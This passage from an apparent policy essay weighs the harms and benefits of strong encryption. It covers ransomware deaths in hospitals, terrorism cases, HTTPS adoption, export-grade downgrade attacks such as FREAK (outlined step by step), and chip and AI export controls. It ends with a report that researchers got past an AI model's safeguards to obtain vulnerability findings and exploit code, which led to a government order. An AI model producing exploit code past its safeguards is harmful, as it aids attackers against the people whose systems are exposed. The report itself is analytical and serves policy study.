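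Ransoms are a small part of the total cost. Sophos found that organizations spent an average of $1.7 million to recover. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That is about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis has traced so far for that year.

Complaints to the police capture very little of this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints about all types of internet crime. Only a few thousand a year are about ransomware (3,156 in 2024). Victims reported ransomware losses of $32.3 million in 2025, up from $12.5 million, according to the anti-scam company ScamVerify. These figures exclude lost business and recovery costs. They are also far below the ransoms traced worldwide, so most victims probably never tell the FBI what they paid.

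### Deaths in hospitals

In 2020 ransomware locked a clinic in the American Midwest out of its records. Staff could not look up patients' allergies or chemotherapy doses, and they canceled 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments. The backups were unusable, so the clinic hired a negotiator, who brought the demand down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, based this story on the negotiator's account, which it could not confirm independently.

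Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, heard the negotiator say that nobody could predict where ransomware would strike next. If that was true, hospitals could not send their sickest patients elsewhere before an attack, and Neprash could treat the date of an attack as almost random when she measured its effect. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates how many patients died because of the attacks. In a 2023 draft, McGlave and colleagues identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and matched them with claims records from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65.

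The economists compared the death rate of patients who were in the hospital when an attack began with that of patients who had recently gone home. Patients still in the hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so some difference would exist even without an attack. To account for this, the economists measured the same difference at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, and subtracted it. They attribute the remaining extra deaths to the attack.

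In the final version, the attack raised a patient's chance of dying in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of about 3.7 percent. When Neprash and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points. They estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in six years, or about one a month, according to Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. These figures imply that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in the hospital when the attacks began, since 1.27 percent of 5,400 is 69.

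The confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 20 to 125 deaths. The draft's main estimate was only 0.77 points and was not statistically significant. The draft also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reported the earlier estimate of 42 to 67 deaths.

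However, the study leaves out many people who may have been harmed. It covers only traditional Medicare patients and stops in 2021. Its estimate of deaths excludes patients who arrived after an attack had begun and people whose ambulances had to go to a hospital farther away. McGlave and colleagues found a smaller rise in deaths among patients admitted during the first week of an attack, but this comparison is less reliable because a hospital under attack turns some patients away.

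Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals. But a study of one attack, cited by Straw and colleagues, found that among people brought to nearby hospitals after a cardiac arrest, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. That result comes from a small number of patients.

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to ransomware. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a 2019 birth in Alabama, during which an attack kept staff from monitoring fetal heartbeats normally. The baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. The parties settled, so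 no court decided whether the attack was to blame. The evidence is stronger for the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of harm to patients and one confirmed death.

### How much of the harm depends on encryption?

Criminals who delete a hospital's files do as much damage as those who encrypt them, but they have nothing to sell. Encryption lets criminals block access to the files where they are stored, then restore it in exchange for payment.

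Criminals can also extort money without encryption. Attackers encrypted data in only 56 percent of the attacks in Sophos' survey. Many gangs also steal files and threaten to publish them. Security researchers at Cisco Talos describe this tactic for Qilin, the most active gang in their 2025 ranking. In Finland, a hacker who had stolen notes from a psychotherapy company blackmailed its patients, and Straw and colleagues link the case to one suicide. Without encryption, this kind of extortion would still exist, but hospitals would probably lose access to their records less often.

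Attackers must break into a system before they can encrypt its data, and they usually do so by simple means. In Sophos' survey, half of the attacks began with malicious emails or phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), and 18 percent began with flaws in software. In 2024 a gang used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments, through a system that did not require a second proof of identity. Its parent company paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost of the attack at about $3 billion. Good backups limit the damage, and two-thirds of the organizations whose data the attackers encrypted used them to recover.

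Criminals also need a way to get paid. Before ransomware became common, many of them sold fake antivirus programs to people who paid by credit card. That business quickly collapsed when payment companies cracked down in 2011. Bitcoin let extortionists collect large sums across borders without a bank that could refuse the payment. Young and Yung's method had been public for well over a decade by then, which suggests that the lack of a safe way to collect payment had been holding ransomware back, although businesses had also come to depend more on their computers.

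Ransomware gangs also benefit from safe havens. Many are based in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Police elsewhere can still disrupt these gangs. LockBit fell from first place in Cisco Talos' 2024 ranking to 35th in 2025 after sustained police pressure, but rival gangs took in some of its partners. Partners can switch gangs easily because many gangs operate as "ransomware as a service", in which programmers write the software and others pay to use it without needing to understand the encryption.

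Assigning encryption a percentage of the blame for ransomware makes little sense. A typical attack needs a way into the victim's systems, encryption to lock the data, a way to collect the ransom and a place to hide, so removing any one of them would prevent much of the harm. Defenders can act against the other three without weakening the encryption that everyone else relies on.

### Child abuse material and drug markets

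Encryption also helps people trade illegal material without being caught. Technology companies check many of the files users send against known images of child sexual abuse, and American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. End-to-end encryption prevents a company from scanning messages as they pass through its servers.

The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of combining related reports, and the center counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. But Meta had also begun encrypting Messenger conversations end to end by default in December 2023, so a fall in reports could mean that people shared less of this material or only that Meta could see less of it. The totals count reports about files, and the same image can circulate for years, so we can't use them to work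 out how many children were abused or how many more were abused because of encryption.

Police have caught some of the people who use hidden sites. Playpen, a site for sharing child sexual abuse material with more than 150,000 users, ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing encrypted traffic through several computers. In 2015 the FBI took over the site's server, kept it running for about two weeks and used hacking software to identify visitors. By 2017 the operation had led to at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, or less than one arrest for every hundred users. Investigators had also identified or rescued 55 American children.

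Online drug markets combine Tor with bitcoin. The first large one, Silk Road, opened in 2011 and sold about $183 million worth of drugs and other illegal goods before the FBI closed it in 2013. Agents arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, in a library while his laptop was open and logged in, so they did not have to break its encryption. Prosecutors linked at least six overdose deaths to drugs sold on the site.

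Silk Road's sales were tiny compared with the nearly $150 billion that Americans spent on four major illegal drugs in 2016, according to the research organization RAND. But revenue can understate the danger, because a small, cheap package of fentanyl contains many lethal doses. Sales records can't show whether a buyer would otherwise have gone to a street dealer, so nobody knows how many deaths these markets have added.

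### Aum Shinrikyo and terrorist plots

The encryption case that came closest to mass killing involved Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin. On March 20, 1995, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Denning and Baugh report that the cult had encrypted its computer records with RSA. The authorities found the key on a floppy disk, and the decrypted files included plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States.

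Encryption did not keep the police from learning of the subway attack in advance, because they seized the records only afterward. They already had other reasons to suspect Aum: sarin had killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, and investigators later found traces of it near the cult's compound. Aum attacked the subway partly to disrupt a police raid it knew was coming. The attack might have killed far more people if the sarin had been purer and Aum had found a better way to spread it. Without the key, prosecutors would have lost important evidence, but the main leaders were already under investigation.

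By the 2010s, terrorists could use encrypted messaging apps for free. *Going Dark* (2017), from the Center for Advanced Studies on Terrorism, says that they were increasingly using these apps to escape surveillance. This is a reason for concern, but we cannot infer from increased use how many attacks the apps made possible.

The FBI's best example comes from Garland, Texas, where two gunmen attacked an exhibition of cartoons in May 2015. That morning, one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas, and the FBI could not read them. Police shot both men dead before they could kill anyone. The FBI might have stopped the gunmen sooner if it could have read the messages in time, although it already had an undercover agent in contact with one of them.

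In December 2019 a Saudi trainee killed three American sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed about four months to open his iPhones and learned from them that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda for years. Encryption delayed this important evidence, but it probably did not prevent a warning, because investigators had not been watching him before the attack and would have had no warrant to read his messages.

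Much deadlier attacks did not depend on encryption, as far as anyone has shown. The September 11 hijackers, who killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, used ordinary email. Before Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, Israeli officials had obtained a detailed plan of the attack but reportedly thought it was beyond the group's ability. Encryption's role in the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people, is less clear. Investigators found an unencrypted text message on a discarded phone saying that the attack was beginning. The phone also had the messaging app Telegram on it, but they could not recover any messages from the app.

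Officials who want access to encrypted messages have every reason to publicize a case in which encryption led to many deaths, and investigators examine the worst attacks in great detail. Yet these officials have not produced a case with a death toll anywhere near that of September 11. Intelligence agencies may know of other cases that they can't discuss, and a plot that nobody discovers leaves no record.

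### The size of the worst harm

The best-measured deaths are those of the hospital patients, probably several dozen Americans in six years. Including younger patients, other countries and the years since 2021 could bring the total into the hundreds. The worst economic losses from a single ransomware attack run to billions of dollars. NotPetya, covered in a later section, cost more, but it only looked like ransomware, and its victims could not recover their files by paying. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which is more than a billion people.

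Victims have also recovered. The number of patients at attacked hospitals returned to normal within about three weeks. In May 2021 an attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Some filling stations ran dry, but fuel was flowing again after six days.

A simultaneous attack on many hospitals would be far worse. About half a million people are in American hospitals on an average day. If ransomware hit every hospital at once and raised each patient's chance of dying by 1.27 percentage points, more than 6,000 people would die. That increase may be too high for younger patients, but it may be much too low overall, because no neighboring hospitals could take the ambulances. The largest attack that McGlave and colleagues recorded hit 22 hospitals.

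## What the defensive uses delivered, and how slowly

The attacks that encryption prevents are harder to count than ransomware payments, because nobody reports it when a thief fails to read a stolen laptop. Advocates of wide distribution expect defensive uses to dominate once everyone can have a tool. With encryption they eventually did, but most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than fifteen years after the government lifted the main controls.

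### The attack each use stops

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, every machine that passes the data along can read and change it. HTTPS, the encrypted version, hides the contents and exposes tampering. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler showed how easy the attack was by releasing Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on. Anyone on an open wireless network could use it to take over a stranger's Facebook account with a double click. Three months later, Facebook began offering HTTPS on all its pages.

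HTTPS protects data only while it travels between the browser and the site. A fraudulent site can use it too, and a thief who breaks into a shop's database can steal card numbers even if they were sent over HTTPS.

In shops, cryptography mainly prevents card counterfeiting. The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. The chip in a newer card uses a secret key to compute a new code for each purchase, so a copied code won't work for the next one. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American merchants with chip readers fell 87 percent between September 2015 and March 2019. Some criminals switched to buying online with stolen card numbers, where the chip isn't used.

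Encrypting stored data protects it if someone steals a laptop that is switched off. It does little against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, because the computer decrypts files for anyone logged in as an authorized user. End-to-end encryption protects messages from whoever controls the service that carries them, including a hacker who has broken into its servers.

Software companies also use cryptographic signatures to prove that their updates are genuine. This use may matter most for catastrophic risk, because someone who could forge updates for a popular operating system might take over hundreds of millions of machines. Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in the Middle East in 2012, spread within networks by posing as a Windows update. Its makers exploited an outdated method that Microsoft was still using for some certificates.

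The export controls had exempted signatures and banking products, so chip cards and signed updates would probably have spread even if the controls had stayed. Lifting the controls mattered more for web browsing, stored data and messaging.

### The spread of web encryption

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s. For the next two decades, many sites used it only for logging in and paying, if at all. Monteiro cites estimates that 40 percent of internet traffic was encrypted in 2016 and 80 percent in 2019. Other measures give different levels but show a similar rise:

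| What is counted | 2015 or early 2016 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45% | 95–99% |
| Pages loaded in Firefox, worldwide | 39% | about 80% |
| Websites | under 40% | at least 88% |
| Requests from people on Cloudflare's network | not available | 98.6% |

The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the Firefox figures from Willison (2025), and the share of websites from APNIC's *Ten years of Let’s Encrypt* (2026). The newest number, from June and July 2026, is in *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) by TechnologyChecker, a software vendor that analyzed data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

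The measures differ because a popular site counts as one website but receives billions of page loads. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic in Chrome goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. When Thompson and colleagues left these out, the encrypted share rose from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux computers and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. TechnologyChecker found a much lower share in China, 86.8 percent, but Cloudflare has little presence there.

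The last few percent still matter because an attacker who controls part of the network needs only one unencrypted page load to send the user somewhere malicious, even if every other site she visits uses HTTPS.

### Why adoption rose so late

A browser needs assurance that a public key belongs to the site it is visiting, not to an impostor. Organizations called certificate authorities provide this by checking who controls the site and signing a certificate for its key. Until 2015, most site owners had to pay for a certificate, install it by hand and repeat the process when it expired.

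That September, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) began issuing free certificates through Let's Encrypt. Software on a website's server could request, install and renew them. ISRG (2025) reports that the service issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for small businesses, built the service into their systems, so their customers did not need to know about certificates.

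The Snowden disclosures had already given companies a motive to encrypt, and several responded by using HTTPS more, according to Kehl and colleagues. The engineers who write internet standards declared in a 2014 document that pervasive monitoring is an attack and that future protocols should be designed to resist it.

Encryption had also come to require little computing power. When Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, its engineers found that encryption used less than 1 percent of the servers' processing power. Intel began building AES instructions into its processors the same year. Yet most page loads were still unencrypted five years later, so processing demands cannot have been the only obstacle.

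Browser makers then pressured the sites that had not changed. Chrome began marking all HTTP pages "Not Secure" in 2018 and made HTTPS the default in its address bar in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). Since October 2026 it has asked every user for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that people could miss the old label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. Google could take this step because few unencrypted sites were left. In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

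These changes overlapped, so we can't say how much each contributed. Aas (2025) runs the organization behind Let's Encrypt and would have reason to give it all the credit, but he does not do so in *A Note from our Executive Director*.

Most people did not pick up encryption tools to protect themselves, although one might expect millions to do so from the argument that defenders outnumber attackers. Instead, a few browser makers, hosting companies and nonprofits changed the settings for everyone else. These organizations could do this because encryption was legal, free and already present in ordinary software, so wide availability was necessary for the defense but not enough.

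### What is it worth?

The best-known estimate of the benefits of AES, $250 billion, comes from *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study commissioned by NIST. The study surveyed companies and public agencies about what they would have spent if AES had never existed. Of the 169 that responded, 74 gave enough figures to calculate a benefit. For those 74 alone, the benefits were about 29 times what NIST had spent on the program.

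The economists estimated figures for the other 95 based on their industry and type of organization, which brought the total to $8.9 billion. They then scaled up the results for seven sectors according to how many people each sector employed. The 13 respondents in health care employed less than half a percent of that sector's workforce, so the economists in effect multiplied their $555 million in benefits by 224. The resulting $124 billion is about half of the final estimate, and one or two unusual answers could change it by tens of billions.

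The study compares AES with a market in which companies used several competing ciphers, not with having no encryption or keeping the export controls. Some of the savings come from easier compatibility between systems and from speed, since AES ran about six times faster than the cipher it replaced. Leech and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, because they left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents and assumed that companies would have had to deal with only one extra cipher. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who helped design a rival to AES, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study's quality.

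The survey gives better evidence of how slowly organizations adopted AES. AES became a federal standard in 2001, but private organizations first used it in their data centers in 2010, on average, and did not finish switching until 2014. More than three-quarters said switching required significant upgrades to hardware or software. The economists had expected widespread demand for a stronger cipher than the old one but did not find it.

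Economists have also tested whether encryption kept data safe. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9 percent of them had a data breach that became public. Surprisingly, having encryption software was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in that rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65).

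Hospitals with more valuable data might both buy encryption and suffer more breaches, which would make encryption look harmful when it was not. Miller and Tucker tried to rule this out in two ways, and encryption was still associated with more breaches. They first adjusted for each hospital's size, finances and other software. They then used differences between state laws. Many states required organizations to tell people when their data had been lost, but some excused organizations that had encrypted the data. This gave hospitals in those states a reason to buy encryption that was unrelated to their own risk.

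The increase came from lost equipment and insider fraud. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may have taken less care of computers they believed were protected, though they had no direct evidence of this. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car in Michigan. It held the encrypted records of 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it, so the encryption gave no protection.

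However, the study counts publicized breaches, not harm to patients. The main purpose of encrypting a laptop is to keep anyone from reading it if it is lost, but the loss could count as a breach even if the encryption worked. The hospitals also reported only whether they used encryption, not which data they encrypted.

The findings also may not apply today. Hackers caused only 2 percent of the medical breaches in the study's data, but more than three-quarters of the large breaches reported to the US health department in 2023. The study is good reason to doubt that buying encryption software makes an organization safe, but much weaker evidence that encryption makes patients worse off.

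Neither study estimated how many disasters encryption has prevented. The case that encryption lowers catastrophic risk therefore depends mostly on what it protects, such as payments and software updates, and on how much society would suffer if criminals could freely tamper with them.

### The weak modes that outlived the rules

The export limits continued to cause security problems long after they ended. In the 1990s, web software included a special export-grade mode with 512-bit RSA keys, alongside the 40-bit limit on ordinary ones. Programmers left this mode in place after 2000, partly so that old browsers could still connect, and later products inherited it. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that could force modern browsers to use it:

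1. A browser sends a website a list of the encryption methods it supports. An attacker who controls part of the network between them replaces the list with a request for export-grade RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed to show that it is genuine.
3. The browser did not ask for a weak key and should refuse it, but a programming error makes it accept.
4. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret from which both sides will calculate their session keys. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, recovers the secret and can then read or alter everything that follows.

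By then, factoring a 512-bit number took only hours and could cost as little as $100, according to the security training company Feisty Duck. Servers often reused the same weak key, so an attacker could break it in advance.

Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned more than 14 million sites for vulnerable servers, according to Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that over a third of sites with trusted certificates were exposed. The technology news site LWN pointed out that the NSA's own website was vulnerable. David Adrian, who analyzed the scans, told Threatpost (2016) that his team had not thought anyone still supported export-grade encryption.

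Two months later, Adrian and others announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's key-exchange method. The attack exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so a browser could be vulnerable even if its programmers had made no mistake. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped discover Logjam, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that about 8 percent of the million most popular sites supported the export-grade version of the key exchange, as did 29 percent of mail servers.

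Most of these servers used the same 512-bit prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week on calculations for that prime, after which they could break a connection in about a minute. They estimated that a government could do the same for a 1,024-bit prime, at far greater expense. Breaking the most common 1,024-bit prime would have let it eavesdrop on 18 percent of the top million HTTPS sites.

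The DROWN attack followed in March 2016. It exploited SSLv2, an obsolete protocol from 1995 that many servers still accepted. The attacker recorded modern encrypted connections, then sent the server thousands of altered copies of the recorded data through the old protocol. The server's replies used 40-bit keys. Breaking those keys revealed enough to decrypt about one in a thousand of the recorded connections. The computing cost about $440 and took less than eight hours.

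About a third of all HTTPS servers, or 11.5 million, were vulnerable to DROWN. Roughly half of these did not accept SSLv2 themselves but shared a key with another machine that did, such as an old mail server.

Software makers soon released fixes, and there are no well-documented cases of criminals using any of the three attacks. Programmers were also partly to blame, since they could have removed the old modes at any time after 2000. Still, a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left Americans exposed fifteen years after it ended, because software still supported the old modes.

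Browser makers can now force changes much faster. On December 3, 2026, after the NSA's warning about elliptic curves, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Sites that depend on those keys have less than four months to get new certificates before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

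### Hackers in the telephone network

Ordinary phone calls and text messages never got end-to-end encryption, and American law requires telephone companies to be able to tap them for the police. The companies therefore control this powerful capability on everyone else's behalf, so their record is a useful test of the argument that concentrated control is dangerous.

In the fall of 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of December the White House had counted nine such companies. The hackers obtained records of the calls and texts of more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area. Officials thought the hackers had intercepted the conversations of fewer than 100 people, including some involved in both presidential campaigns.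 The hackers also reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching.

In December 2024, while the companies were still trying to remove the hackers, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. "Encryption is your friend," said Jeff Greene of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Two weeks later, CISA told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI also publicly advised using encryption, but it recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for systems from which police can still obtain readable messages with a court order.

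Before Salt Typhoon, in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. These cases support the warning from opponents of the Clipper chip that access built for the police would attract other users.

However, the American companies' main failure was poor basic security. The hackers did not need the wiretap systems to get in, and they could have stolen call records even if those systems had never existed. End-to-end encryption would have protected the intercepted conversations, but the phone companies could still have seen much of the metadata. Encryption also can't correct users' mistakes. In March 2025, senior American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they discussed plans to bomb Yemen.

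The intrusion is strong evidence that a trusted holder can lose control of a capability. Governments that spy on their critics provide the best evidence on a separate question, whether such holders will abuse the capability themselves.

### Journalists and dissidents

As protests spread in Tunisia around the start of 2011, someone with control over the country's internet providers inserted password-recording code into Facebook's login page. The attack worked because the page was unencrypted. Facebook's engineers blocked the code by sending all Tunisian users to the encrypted (HTTPS) version.

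Governments with less control over the connection then had to attack the certificates or the phones. Later in 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. In 2023, the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy announced that he would run for president. The research group Citizen Lab found that when he visited unencrypted websites on his phone, equipment in the network redirected him to a site that tried to install Predator spyware. He could have avoided that attack if every site he visited had used HTTPS.

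Spyware can defeat even well-designed encryption by reading messages on the phone itself. In 2018, Citizen Lab found signs of the Pegasus spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. He had exchanged hundreds of WhatsApp messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered that October. In 2019, WhatsApp found that customers of NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, had targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including at least 100 journalists, activists and other members of civil society.

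Encryption has therefore helped ordinary citizens more than the people a government most wants to watch, because hacking everyone's phone would cost too much. But a government may not need to hack anyone if it controls the companies that run the services. WeChat, China's main messaging app, encrypts messages on the way to its servers but not end to end, so the Chinese authorities can obtain them.

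We can't tell from these individual cases how much encryption has reduced repression overall, but they suggest that a tool protects dissidents better when everyone uses it. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkish authorities treated use of ByLock, a little-known encrypted messaging app, as evidence of membership in the movement they blamed. They identified about 100,000 users and prosecuted many of them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that convicting a teacher largely on this basis had violated his rights. He stood out because he used an unusual app, whereas a dissident on WhatsApp uses the same encryption as billions of people who aren't involved in politics.

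## Whether restrictions can stop a capability from spreading

Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption in the 1990s could get it, long before companies built it into the products most people use. Opponents of the export controls argued that they were pointless because criminals and hostile governments would buy or download encryption elsewhere. Supporters of open AI models make the same argument today. Encryption is a good test of this argument because researchers twice counted the encryption products available outside the United States.

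### Two counts of foreign encryption products

In June 1999, seven months before the government lifted most of the controls, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than a similar count had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with keys longer than the old 56-bit standard. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

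The controls also helped some foreign companies get started. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory panel on the German firm Brokat, which offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. Two of the five researchers worked for a company that sold encryption software. But the researchers published their list of products, so anyone could check the count.

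*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, February 2016) repeated a 1999 survey and found 865 products. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany, and 44 percent of the foreign products were free. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but neither count was complete, and by 2016 users anywhere could download nearly all of the products, whereas many of the earlier ones had been available only by mail.

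Some developers could also move out of a government's reach. The encrypted phone company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. Schneier and colleagues concluded that if Congress required back doors in American products, smart criminals would switch to foreign ones, and the police would catch only those too ignorant or lazy to switch.

Although these products were available, the wiretap reports suggest that the great majority of criminals did not use any of them.

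### Whom the controls delayed

The strongest evidence that the controls had an effect comes from both sides of the dispute. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA jointly studied the market and found that American software still dominated it. They thought the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the controls, described them in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) as "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption."

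The controls can be called both useless and a powerful obstacle because they affected different people differently. People who went looking for strong encryption could find it, but those who used whatever came with the browser usually got a 40-bit key. The controls kept strong encryption out of default products for most of the 1990s, and encryption later had its largest effects, both good and bad, through such products.

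Export rules probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by years rather than decades. Strong encryption took more than ten years after 2000 to become the default, but mostly for other reasons.

Ordinary users therefore lost more than determined attackers did. Ordinary criminals also used default products, but so few of them encrypted anything in the 1990s that the police can't have gained much. The NSA may have gained more, because foreign companies and officials who used weakened American software remained easier to spy on. Only classified records could show how much the NSA learned this way.

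Whether such a control reduces catastrophic risk depends on who would cause the catastrophe. If the danger comes from a few determined people, a rule that mainly slows everyone else leaves those few with the capability and weakens their targets. If it comes from the many people who might misuse a tool if it were already on their computer, making the tool slightly harder to get could prevent a lot of harm.

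### What makes a control enforceable

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (RAND, 2024), Michael Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One difference he stressed is between physical and virtual assets. Inspectors can count and guard uranium, but anyone with a copy of a program can make another.

A control is also easier to enforce when only a few suppliers exist, because officials can watch them all. It helps if someone can detect forbidden use, and if the other countries that could supply the technology agree to restrict it too. AI is harder to classify than encryption because it involves several things that meet these conditions to very different degrees:

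| | Scarce physical input | Few suppliers | Detectable use | Agreement among states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | No | No | Rarely | Partial in the 1990s |
| AI served from a company's computers | Yes, large numbers of chips | Yes, for the best models | Yes, by the company | Little so far |
| Open-weight models | For training, much less for use | Before publication only | Rarely, on private machines | No |
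| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Partly, since large data centers are hard to hide | Partial |

A company that serves a model from its own computers can refuse customers, read their requests and close their accounts. AI companies rely on these powers to enforce their limits on codebreaking research, and would not have them over a thief who copied the weights.

Advanced chips meet the conditions best. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted some chipmaking equipment.

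Even so, people disagree about how well the chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call them a cautionary tale. The gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed while the controls were in force, and they think the controls may have sped this up by pushing China to build a cheaper industry of its own. They also report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026.

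That share is weak evidence about capability, because customers may choose a model for its price. A narrowing gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. Officials had also expected the encryption rules to achieve no more than delay.

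States find it hard to agree even on what to restrict. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list, partly in response to the abuse of spyware. The wording was so broad that it also covered the reports of software flaws that researchers send one another across borders. An American expert group spent years renegotiating it, and the negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive work. China and Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, are not members of the arrangement.

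### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both were the same underlying system, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer networks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12. The company now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

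Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, argued that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

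The Commerce Department had used a procedure that lets it impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule meant to stop goods from reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used that rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

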